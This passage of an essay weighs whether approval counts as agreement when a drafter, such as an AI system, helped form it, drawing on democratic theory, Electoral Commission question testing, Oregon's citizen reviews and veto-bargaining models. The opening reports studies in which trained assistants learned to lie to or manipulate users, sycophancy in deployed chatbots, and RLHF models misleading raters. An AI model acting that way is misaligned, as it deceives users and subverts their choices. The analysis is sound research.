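The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to change the harmful behaviour, but could improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With the booking assistant, however, this filtering replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to talk the user out of travelling.

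These results show what such training can produce but don't measure how often it happens in real products. The researchers used language models to simulate users and designed them to reward bad replies. They call the smoking scenario unrealistic, though they argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly give similar feedback. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where Carroll's model suggests the incentives would be stronger, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. It found that RLHF could teach models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

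Later evidence from deployed systems mostly concerns sycophancy, or unjustified agreement with the user. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem in a public chatbot. Its developers built models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found that users often gave a thumbs-up while exchanging pleasantries with the chatbot at the end of a conversation, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, even when these led to a better answer. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the predictions as a direct training target and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

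Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem comes from training on preferences, judging by the titles of two 2026 papers, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Williams and colleagues had also noted that models might pick up some sycophancy earlier, from the text they are first trained on.

Sycophancy is closer to fitting a user's views than to moving them, since the chatbot adjusts its answer to what the user already believes. It is therefore weaker evidence for Carroll's concern than the smoking experiment, although it comes from real products. But Anderson and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models did change users, making them more dependent on the system and less inclined to help others.

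## Does agreement still count if the drafter helped to form it?

Politicians shaped the opinions of the people whose approval they sought long before AI systems could. Since at least the 1940s, democratic theorists have argued about what such approval is worth, and their answers also apply to other drafters and ratifiers.

### A manufactured will

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the will of the people is "the product and not the motive power of ...". He thought a typical citizen puts less effort into mastering a political problem than into a game of bridge, so most people have no definite opinion on most issues. Politicians and interest groups can then supply one, much as advertisers create demand for a product.

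Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, identifies two objections to the idea that the people rule. The first is that a popular will has to exist before anyone can carry it out. The second is that citizens have to form that will independently of pressure groups and propaganda, which is the circularity problem applied to a whole political system.

Schumpeter narrowed the meaning of democracy. In his account, voters have only "the opportunity of accepting or refusing the men who are to rule them", which is close to a ratifier's role. An election settles who governs, but it doesn't show that the government's policies fit what voters want. He thought undemocratic rulers sometimes deliver what people want more reliably, citing Napoleon's handling of church and state as an example.

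He also accepted that some groups have wants of their own. Unemployed people may want benefits for decades before a leader turns that want into a political force. This suggests that some leaders voice an existing want while others create a new one, but it can be hard to tell which has happened.

### The constituency paradox

Disch (2012), in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, starts from the same observation as Schumpeter, that representatives help to create the constituent interests they claim merely to stand for. If a party persuades people to want a policy and then enacts it, the fact that they got what they wanted is little evidence that the party represents them.

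Lisa Disch, a political scientist who has also served on a city council, doesn't treat this as a failure of democracy. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she says that people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative. A representative who only follows instructions changes nothing, while a creative one may change what constituents think is worth fighting for. She gives the example of lead in petrol, which few Americans worried about in the 1970s until others, who worried on their behalf, persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. It would be odd to dismiss their support because they hadn't asked for the change.

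Disch does object to manipulation. Drawing on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she says American and British leaders had already decided to invade Iraq when they staged a search for weapons of mass destruction to win public support. She considers this worse than a lie because they pretended to be investigating whether to go to war. A drafter who holds a public consultation after settling on the final proposal does something similar on a smaller scale.

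Short of that line, Disch thinks the usual standard has to change, since representatives can't simply respond to preferences that they help to form. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) proposes judging the political system as a whole by its "reflexivity", roughly how far it draws out people's objections and responds to them. Her later book, *Making Constituencies*, builds on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's argument that institutions encourage some conflicts and suppress others. We would then ask which conflicts a policy or campaign opens up and which it keeps out of politics.

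Alberta's fourth referendum question shows how this differs from a concern about wording. The government asked whether to charge people with non-permanent immigration status for health care, which divided voters over newcomers. A question about how much to spend on hospitals might have divided them over taxes instead. By Disch's standard, that choice of subject could matter more than any votes the government gained by calling the fee "reasonable". The agenda-setter model can't represent this choice because it assumes that all proposals fall on one line, which is fixed in advance.

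Her standard identifies what to examine but not which conflicts are worth having. If politics creates every interest, it is unclear on what basis anyone could say that a campaign divided people in the wrong way. But the evidence doesn't require such a strong claim. The defeat of Alberta's four constitutional questions suggests that some preferences are hard for drafters to change.

### Educating people about their interests

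A rival standard permits a drafter to change people's minds if the change brings them closer to their enlightened interests, meaning what they would want if they were well informed and had thought it through. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, discusses politicians who act on what they expect voters to approve at the next election rather than what they promised at the last one. Such politicians have a reason to change voters' minds before then. Mansbridge judges them by deliberative criteria, which concern the quality of their exchanges with voters. Under these criteria, politicians may educate voters but not manipulate them.

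The political scientist John Zaller used a similar test. As Ingham reports, Zaller held that elites dominate public opinion when they induce people to hold opinions those people would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. Support for unleaded petrol probably passes this test, since people who know what lead does to children have good reason to pay more, but support that a school board wins by falsely claiming a roof is failing does not.

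The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Mansbridge's "selection model", in which voters choose a representative who already wants what they want, instead of relying mainly on the threat of dismissal. The representative's reasons must be "exogenous", so that the two sides would have similar aims even if voters couldn't punish anyone. But this condition concerns only where the representative's wants come from, so a drafter who has always wanted a large budget satisfies it even after persuading the ratifier to want one too. Mansbridge adds that both sides should keep asking each other whether they still agree and whether their reasons have changed. This could reveal that the drafter created the agreement, but it would also give a persuasive drafter another chance to argue.

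Disch's work suggests two objections to the enlightened standard. First, the standard assumes that interests exist before anyone represents them, and the constituency paradox casts doubt on that. Even a fully informed voter might be undecided about how to weigh schools against taxes. Second, whoever educates her also chooses which considerations to put first, and that choice could decide her vote.

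Her other objection is that the wealthy would have an advantage if representatives could only clarify existing demands. Democracy Paradox quotes her as saying that large numbers of people rarely organise themselves, and that those who do are most likely to be wealthy people who feel that their property is under threat. She is therefore willing to tolerate more of what might look like manipulation in order to mobilise everyone else. This is a strong argument against waiting for demands to arise unprompted, but a weaker one against the enlightened standard itself, because people who have never organised still have interests that a representative could take into account.

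James (2015), in *Constituency Deliberation*, goes further and argues that nobody can distinguish education from manipulation empirically. This seems too strong when a drafter has influenced people's factual beliefs. Heller and Lyon, for example, found good evidence that the bare tax warning in Texas misled some people. James's claim is more plausible when a drafter has changed how much people care about something, since there is then no factual error to correct.

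### How people can control policy with opinions that others shaped

Ingham accepts Schumpeter's low opinion of voters for the sake of argument but rejects his conclusion. Ingham defines the people as controlling policy in some area if any policy they collectively wanted would become law. This can be true even when they want nothing in particular, because it depends on what would happen if they did.

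Suppose an autocrat knows nothing about monetary policy and has no wishes about it, but the head of the central bank would carry out any wish he formed, to avoid being dismissed. The autocrat controls monetary policy, just as a rider controls a horse if he lets it choose the path but could turn it at any time. He would not have this control if he were unable to form a wish, for example because he was in a coma.

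Suppose next that an adviser can convince the autocrat of anything about how a policy will affect unemployment. The autocrat still decides whether the policy goes ahead, which is why the adviser bothers to deceive him, but he has lost control over unemployment. Ingham compares him to a novice investor who has a self-serving financial adviser. The investor controls his own portfolio but not when he will be able to retire. Similarly, a client who signs a contract may fully control whether it takes effect but have little control over what it does to him.

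Control over policy is therefore not enough for the people to rule. If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy the adviser chose, the adviser would control policy through the autocrat. Ingham calls this power dominating control, and popular rule, in his account, also requires that nobody have it over the people's opinions. Weaker influence is compatible with popular rule, even when it is manipulative.

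He doubts that elites have dominating control in a competitive democracy. One reason is that voters use a party's position as a clue about a policy only while they trust it. In a survey experiment by John Bullock, Republicans became more supportive of expanding Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, after reading a fictitious claim that their party favoured this. But if the party endorsed a massive expansion of welfare, many supporters would conclude that its positions no longer reflected conservative views.

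Ingham's other reason is that even if each party controlled its own supporters' opinions, the rival parties' efforts could cancel out and leave nobody in control of the majority. If all the parties agreed on an unpopular policy, one of them could win votes by opposing it. He compares the parties to producers in a competitive market, who can't set the price as a group. Experiments partly support him, since opposing frames weaken each other when people hear both. James doesn't think competition among elites is enough to make representation legitimate, and would also create opportunities for constituents to respond when someone claims to speak for them.

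### A ratifier who has only a veto

Ingham's conditions are about a whole people and its government, but they can also be applied to the agenda-setter model. The status quo is again at 0 and the drafter's ideal point at 1, and nobody tries to persuade anyone.

| Policy the ratifier wants | Policy the ratifier gets |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

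The ratifier gets exactly what they want only if they want the status quo or the drafter's ideal. If they want something between 0 and 0.5, the outcome responds to their wishes but overshoots them. Control in Ingham's sense requires the outcome to match whatever the ratifier wants, so a veto alone doesn't provide it, even when the ratifier's opinions are entirely their own. The autocrat does better because he can replace the banker. A ratifier who could dismiss the drafter, or ask someone else for a competing draft, would be in a situation closer to the autocrat's.

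A veto is still worth having. Ingham points out that advertisers sometimes manipulate how people spend their money, but people would still lose something important if a stranger took over their spending. Similarly, a ratifier without a veto could not keep the status quo, and the drafter could impose 1 without persuading anyone.

But the absence of dominating control doesn't protect this ratifier enough. A drafter at 1 only needs to move the ratifier's ideal point from 0.25 to 0.5, which doesn't require the power to make the ratifier want any policy whatever. Influence that Ingham could reasonably tolerate in an election between rival parties can therefore get a monopoly drafter exactly the policy it wants.

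### A single AI drafter with no rival

Suppose a town's voters rely on one AI system that both drafts a proposal and answers their questions about it. Ingham's reasons for doubting that anyone dominates public opinion barely apply here. Voters can learn a party's leanings from its record, but most users of a biased autocomplete didn't notice the bias. And no rival has an incentive to point out what the system left out. Several AI systems would help only if they had different biases. If they all favoured the same considerations, voters would be like an electorate whose parties all agree.

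The experiments so far show influence well short of control. Strong opponents of the Massachusetts drug measure, for example, remained opposed on average after a chatbot argued for it. These results suggest that an AI can't make people want just anything, but a small influence could still be enough to sway a ratifier who is already close to approving what the drafter wants.

Ingham defines control by what an agent could bring about if it wanted to, which makes some AI drafters hard to classify. The Habermas Machine, for example, has no preferred policy. If such a system changes people's opinions, it may do so without anyone controlling the result. But a company that could instruct the system to favour a policy might have dominating control without ever using it. Ingham gives the example of a billionaire who buys a newspaper and lets the editors do as they like, but still controls the coverage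 because it would change if he wanted it to.

For the same reason, Ingham rejects Zaller's test. By that test, elites who could make people believe anything would not dominate them, as long as they used this power only to spread well-informed opinions. Voters guided by an AI with the same power might approve sensible proposals every time, but they would have approved other proposals just as readily if the AI had guided them differently.

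### Asking people again later

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. People's choices are then not always independent evidence of what is good for them. Several proposals look for a better standard in what people would want at another time or under other conditions. Kanwal and Tran offer a detailed proposal for AI called Constructive Alignment, which treats a person's preferences as changing during contact with an AI system and sets limits on how the system may change them.

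One limit is reflective endorsement, which asks whether people, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, would rather events had gone differently. Kanwal and Tran write the requirement as

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, including the outcome, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time *T*. *D* is how dissatisfied those preferences make the person with τ, and ε is how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. The person must not strongly prefer any readily available alternative.

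This check is useful against influence that fades, because voters who return to their earlier views will regret approving a bond because a chatbot persuaded them. It also allows some welcome influence, such as the fitness app's nudges in Carroll and colleagues' example.

However, the AI may have shaped the final preferences too. Bob, the user whom a system led to believe in conspiracy theories, endorses what happened to him. A drafter can also pass this check by influencing people more. Suppose the drafter gets its ideal policy, 1, by moving the ratifier's ideal point from 0.25 to 0.5. Looking back, the ratifier would have preferred 0.5, so the drafter fails if 0.5 was readily available. If the drafter moves the ratifier all the way to 1, the ratifier has no regrets and the drafter passes. If the only available alternative was the status quo, 0, the drafter passes in both cases, because a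 ratifier at 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Waiting longer before checking doesn't help if the influence lasts or the person keeps using the system.

Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. Their principle of bounded influence compares a person's preferences with those they would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θ_t with the AI], E[θ_t under the baseline]),

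where *d* measures distance and E is the average over the ways events could turn out. They cap both this gap at every moment and its sum over time, so a shift that lasts uses up more of the allowance than a brief one.

This avoids the circularity because the AI did not shape the baseline preferences. A full conversion from 0.25 to 1 creates a gap of 0.75, however happy the ratifier is with it. But small permitted shifts can still have large effects when the ratifier has only a veto. With a cap of 0.1, a ratifier whose baseline is 0.25 can move to 0.35 and will then accept 0.7 instead of 0.5. One whose baseline is 0.4 can move to 0.5 and will then accept the drafter's preferred proposal in full.

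Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing them. Also, because the formula compares averages, it could show no gap for an AI that was equally likely to push someone's preferences up or down by the same amount.

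Their other requirements cover different kinds of influence. Epistemic integrity means that the AI must not, on average, make the factual beliefs that people's preferences depend on less accurate. This rules out a false claim about the school roof, but it might allow a one-sided selection of true claims, which could make each belief more accurate and still leave voters with an unbalanced picture.

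A person is internally coherent when her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values do not conflict. If an advertisement makes a voter want a new sports hall while she remains committed to low taxes, the lasting conflict is a sign that something has gone wrong. If the drafter also changed her commitment to low taxes, there would be no conflict to reveal the problem.

Kanwal and Tran also want an AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. For the school board, that could mean proposing a small first loan and a second vote later, instead of committing everyone for 20 years. This requirement is the least circular, because nobody has to identify the voters' true preferences first.

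The paper is a theoretical sketch and leaves others to settle the measures, caps and baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that once preferences can change, alignment has no single definition until someone decides which changes count as improvements. An AI applying their rules would also have to infer people's preferences from words and behaviour that it was influencing.

### What each position implies for the veto test

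Suppose a school board has an AI write a loan proposal and answer voters' questions about it. Nobody campaigns against the loan, and it passes with 60% of the vote.

Schumpeter would say that the vote settled the matter and revealed nothing about an independent popular will. Disch would care less about the 60% than about how the proposal divided the town. The AI may have presented the vote as parents against retired homeowners, so that nobody asked whether the developers whose new houses filled the classrooms should pay. A yes vote can't show whether people who thought the developers should pay ever had a chance to say so.

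On the enlightened standard, the approval counts if well-informed voters would also have given it. The board would have to check what the AI told people and what it left out, however large the majority. Under Kanwal and Tran's rules, the board would ask voters again once the school was open and compare their preferences with those they would have had without the AI.

Ingham's position is the most favorable to the vote, because the voters could actually refuse the loan and the board needed their consent. But the voters had no way to obtain a smaller loan, and if the AI could have won approval for any loan the board chose, the board was the real ruler.

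None of these positions treats approval alone as proof that the board and the voters want the same thing. Ingham's argument explains why approval the drafter helped to form can still matter as permission, since the board could not have borrowed the money without it. Using that approval as evidence that the two sides' preferences match also requires some idea of how these voters would have answered if a different drafter had put the question to them.

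## How to test whether approval depends on the drafter

In the United Kingdom, the independent Electoral Commission tests referendum questions on members of the public before they reach the ballot. A law from 2000 requires it to report on whether voters will understand the question in a referendum bill, so its review doesn't depend on a lawsuit, as a court-ordered rewrite does. Parliament then decides whether to follow the Commission's advice.

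The Electoral Commission (2015) expects a referendum question to be clear and neutral. Under its guidelines, a neutral question must not mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favourably than another. To check a question, the Commission runs interviews and focus groups and consults parties, likely campaigners, and experts on plain language and accessibility.

### "Do you agree" and "remain or leave"

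The Scottish government wanted to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In late 2012 the research firm Ipsos tested this question for the Electoral Commission by interviewing 203 people and running ten focus groups with 62 more. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that participants understood the question and gave answers that matched their intentions. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought "Do you agree" might lead people towards voting yes. Ashcroft (2013), in *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, quotes a voter who felt free to say no but added that "it goes against the grain with that word".

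The Commission concluded that the phrase had "potentially encouraged people to vote Yes" and advised dropping it, according to The Irish Times' *Scottish referendum wording altered*. The Scottish government accepted the advice, and the 2014 ballot asked, "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

Participants doubted that the original wording would have greatly affected the result. They thought it would sway only people who were very unsure or "easily led". Interviews can't check this guess about other voters. Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions polls, had tried three wordings of the question and found 41%, 39% and 33% support for independence. If the samples were comparable, wording mattered more than the participants expected.

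When the Electoral Commission tested an earlier version of the 2016 European Union referendum question in 2013, it worried that voters might misunderstand whether the UK was already a member. Its researchers tried to make the UK's membership clear while keeping yes and no as the answers, but LSE's *The Electoral Commission’s advice to Parliament* records that "some element of perceived bias" remained in every version. The Commission therefore gave Parliament two options, and the government put the one with yes and no answers in its 2015 bill: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?"

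Another firm, GfK, tested this question in five focus groups and 89 interviews. People understood it, but some participants and campaigners thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for keeping the status quo. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "yes" and "no" with "remain" and "leave", and the government agreed.

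The Commission's concern about the yes-or-no version was that leave campaigners and some of the public might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate. It did not consider the question significantly leading. Interviews are a good way to find out whether people think a question is fair, but a poor way to find out whether it influences them. Most users of the biased autocomplete saw nothing wrong with it, yet their opinions shifted. The Scottish finding that answers matched intentions is good evidence that people did not misread the question, but the wording could also have influenced their intentions. Measuring that influence requires comparing people who read different versions.

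### Citizens who write a summary for other voters

Since 2010, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has given voters an independent account of some ballot measures. A small panel of voters studies one measure and writes a page about it for the rest of the electorate. Gastil and Knobloch (2021), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, followed the first two panels. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected voters, of whom 3.5% replied, and chose 24 people for each panel to match the electorate on characteristics such as age, education and party.

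Over five days, panelists questioned advocates from both sides and chose more witnesses from a list. Their statement listed the findings that at least 14 of them considered relevant and accurate, then the arguments for and against. It appeared in the official pamphlet that the state sends to every voter.

The first panel studied Measure 73, which set a minimum of 25 years in prison for certain repeat sex crimes and 90 days for repeated drunk driving. About 70% of voters supported it that September. According to Gastil's later account, the panelists discovered that the measure could apply to minors and to "sexting", and they voted 21 to 3 against it.

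Shortly before the election, Gastil and Knobloch tested the statement on people who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet, randomly assigning them to four groups. The table shows support among the 431 people who gave a voting intention.

| What people read first | Support for Measure 73 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A letter from Oregon's Secretary of State | 66% |
| The official summary and cost estimate | 66% |
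| The citizens' statement | 40% |

The statement had the most effect on people who had been undecided in August. Among them, 78% of those who read it opposed the measure, compared with 47% in the other groups. Among people who had supported the measure in August, 71% of those who read the statement still did, compared with 88% of the others. The statement also left people less certain. At first, only 45% of its readers were ready to say yes or no, compared with 74% of those who read the official summary. Some of the fall in support may therefore come from supporters who became undecided and were no longer counted in the percentages.

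The 40% figure may not show how much support Measure 73 would have had among well-informed voters. In *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. Reading a panel's statement raised the share of correct answers to factual questions by about 10 points, and Democrats and Republicans benefited about equally. But the review of Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 whose statement did not improve voters' accuracy.

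The factual questions may have missed the points that changed people's minds, and *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* did report an effect on knowledge. Readers probably weren't just following the panel's verdict, since most couldn't say how it had voted. Even so, the evidence that the statement changed votes is stronger than the evidence that it corrected mistakes, so an independent summary can shape preferences too.

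Voters approved Measure 73 by 57% to 43%. By the last week of the campaign, only 42% of likely voters had heard of the review. Money is another obstacle. According to the Oregon Legislature, the state commission that runs the panels had no permanent staff in 2013 and relied on gifts and grants.

### A fuller test

A school board could combine these methods with a randomised experiment to test whether voters' approval of a loan depended on the board's own drafting. Before anyone drafted the proposal, researchers would ask voters what they wanted from the schools, how much they were willing to pay and what they would give up for it. Asking later is unreliable because an assistant that changes people's opinions can also change their memory of what they thought before.

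The researchers should ask about these aims in more than one way, since people may choose one option and put a higher price on another. They should also leave a random half of the voters unasked, because stating an opinion can commit people to it. Comparing the two halves would show whether the early interview affected the vote.

Next, someone with no stake in the loan would write a second version of the ballot question from the loan's terms, without seeing the board's text. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot questions are hard to understand* suggests that a yes should always be a vote for change, that the question should contain no double negatives, and that the text should explain what will change in practice instead of the legal mechanism. An opponent of the loan could write a third version. The amount, purpose and repayment period must be the same in all three, or voters might be responding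 to different proposals. The independent drafter would also add options the board left out, such as a smaller loan, and researchers would test these separately.

The researchers would then give each voter one version at random. Another group would read balanced evidence, which a panel like Oregon's could prepare, before reading the independent version. A warning that the board's text is one-sided would cost less, but warnings did not reliably protect users of biased writing assistants.

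Finally, they would ask everyone again after a delay, while the board could still change its plans. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, a Danish study, asked people for their opinions when they joined, after an information video, after deliberation and again a month later. A month is a useful interval for testing an AI drafter, because more than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect in the British trial had faded by then.

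### An invented example with four groups

Suppose 1,200 voters take part in such a test, with 300 in each group. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Text | Balanced evidence first? | Approve the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drafter's | No | 64% |
| 2 | Independent | No | 52% |
| 3 | An opponent's | No | 47% |
| 4 | Independent | Yes | 60% |

The gap between the drafter's text and the opponent's is 17 points. Its 95% margin of error is

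1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/300 + 0.47 × 0.53/300) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 points, so the true gap is probably between 9 and 25 points. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size. The loan passes with one text and fails with the other, although its terms are identical.

The board's text won 64% approval and the independent text 52%, a difference of 12 points, again with a margin of error of about 8 points. Without the fourth group, readers would naturally conclude that the board's wording had persuaded voters to approve the loan.

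But approval of the independent text rises to 60% when people read balanced evidence first. Information alone may explain 8 of the 12 points by which the board's text led. Perhaps the board's text mentioned that the school roof was failing, the independent text didn't, and voters who learned about the roof from the balanced evidence also tended to approve. The other 4 points are well within the margin of error, so they could be due to chance.

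This doesn't prove that the board's text merely informed people. The margin of error on the 8-point rise is almost 8 points. The board may also have gained its votes with a slogan, while the evidence gave a similar number of people better reasons to approve. To test this, a fifth group could read the same balanced evidence and then the board's text. If its approval was also about 60%, the board's wording would have little influence on informed voters. Approval of 70% would suggest that the wording still moved people who already had the facts. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 4 points would require about 2,300 people in each group.

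If approval in the first group fell to 52% at the follow-up a month later while the fourth group stayed at 60%, the drafter's text would look more like temporary persuasion than useful information. The early record of people's aims would also help explain their approval. Supporters who had wanted safer buildings all along may have found a way to get them, whereas those who had put low taxes first would have changed their priorities.

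### Offering a range of options

All four groups had to choose between the same loan and no loan. The informed 60% might still have preferred to borrow half as much, and rewording the question would not reveal that. The board could instead let voters choose the amount.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, work out when a drafter would offer such a menu voluntarily. In their version of the agenda-setter model, the status quo is at 0, the drafter's ideal point is at 1, and the drafter doesn't know the ratifier's ideal point. The ratifier can pick anything on the menu or keep the status quo.

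Suppose the ratifier's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the drafter's loss is the squared distance from 1. The drafter's best single proposal is 2/3. A ratifier accepts it if their ideal point is at least 1/3, which happens two times in three, and otherwise policy stays at 0. The drafter's expected loss is 1/3 × 1² + 2/3 × (1/3)², or about 0.41. If the drafter instead offers every policy from 0 to 1, the ratifier picks their own ideal point. The drafter's expected loss falls to 0.33, so both sides gain. The average policy also moves closer to what the drafter wants, from 0.44 to 0.5, because the ratifier no longer rejects the proposal a third of the time.

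Kartik and colleagues prove that the drafter does best by offering the full range if the probability density of the ratifier's ideal point never rises between 0 and 1. This means the ratifier is at least as likely to want something near the status quo as something near the drafter's ideal. If the density rises and the drafter's loss equals the distance from 1, the drafter does best by offering only 1. Under intermediate conditions, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1. The school board might then let voters choose any loan from $20 million to $40 million.

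Kartik and colleagues point out that a drafter therefore offers less choice when it expects the ratifier to agree with it. If it knows the ratifier's ideal point exactly, it has no reason to offer a menu. This is a problem for AI drafting because a system that predicts people's preferences well can avoid the vetoes that would otherwise push it to compromise. To get a menu, ratifiers would probably have to demand one or write the requirement into the rules.

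Letting the ratifier choose from the full range of options also gives the drafter less to gain from persuasion. With a single proposal, moving the ratifier's ideal point from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the outcome from 0.5 to 1. With the full range, the same shift moves the outcome only from 0.25 to 0.5, and the drafter gets 1 only by moving the ideal point all the way to 1. A ratifier who picks 1 when everything from 0 to 1 is available also gives much better evidence of sharing the drafter's preferences than one who accepts 1 to avoid 0, although that evidence is still circular if the drafter persuaded the ratifier to prefer 1.

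The model has one ratifier, who knows what they want. A referendum would need a rule for combining people's choices, such as adopting the median amount. Ratifiers may also be unable to judge the options. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a drafter who knows which policies are feasible and a ratifier who can only sometimes evaluate the one proposed. Their main example has eight feasible policies, and the ratifier can evaluate the proposal one time in four. The drafter proposes something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but only 34% of proposals pass, because a ratifier who can't evaluate a proposal has reason to fear that the drafter picked it at their expense.

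A veto in that situation is not evidence that the proposal was bad for the ratifier. Ali and colleagues show that both sides can gain if the ratifier is able to evaluate proposals more often, which is another reason to provide balanced evidence. They also find that a menu can help both sides if it covers enough of the feasible policies. A narrow menu can make acceptance less likely than a single proposal would. A menu of three building plans chosen by the school board could easily be too narrow.

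### Where the test is weakest

A drafter may have influenced people's aims even if researchers record those aims before a draft exists. A school board may have spent years telling parents that the buildings are too small, and voters may have used an AI assistant for everyday questions long before it drafted the loan proposal. The early record can then show only what the latest draft changed. Researchers could look for voters who had less contact with the drafter, but they would probably differ in other ways too.

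The independent drafter may not be independent of the board. If a consultant writes the second version with the same AI model that the board used, both texts may stress safe classrooms and leave out the effect on rents. Approval might then be 64% with one and 63% with the other, and the board would wrongly conclude that its drafting had made no difference. The balanced evidence could be slanted in the same way. The opponent's version is a useful check if the opponent writes it without the model.

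There may also be no neutral wording for the independent drafter to find. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* states that a question must not suggest an answer, "particularly by mentioning the presumed consequences" of the vote, but the Center for Civic Design wants ballot text to explain practical outcomes. The code also requires voters to be able to answer yes or no, but the UK's Electoral Commission advised against a yes-or-no question in 2015 because people thought it favoured one side. In Scotland, both campaigns immediately accepted the Commission's wording, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?*, but a question both sides consider fair can still influence voters.

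Without a neutral version, the 52% in the invented example is just one more drafter's result, not the true level of support for the loan. The range of results is still informative. If the loan won a majority even with the opponent's text, the board could say its own wording hadn't produced that majority. In the example, approval runs from 47% to 64%, so the board can't say that about voters who have seen only the ballot text. Remaining in Canada would have passed this check in the May poll of Albertans, since it won clearly under both the official question and the simpler one.

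Researchers can't assign a single ratifier, such as a mayor, to four groups, because she can read a draft for the first time only once. She could write down the terms she wants before she opens the draft, then compare the two. If she signs many contracts, she could also toss a coin each time to decide whether her AI assistant or a colleague prepares the draft. With 50 contracts from each and approval rates around 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 percentage points, so she would notice only a large effect. She would also learn only the average effect, not whether she would have rejected a particular contract if her colleague had drafted it.
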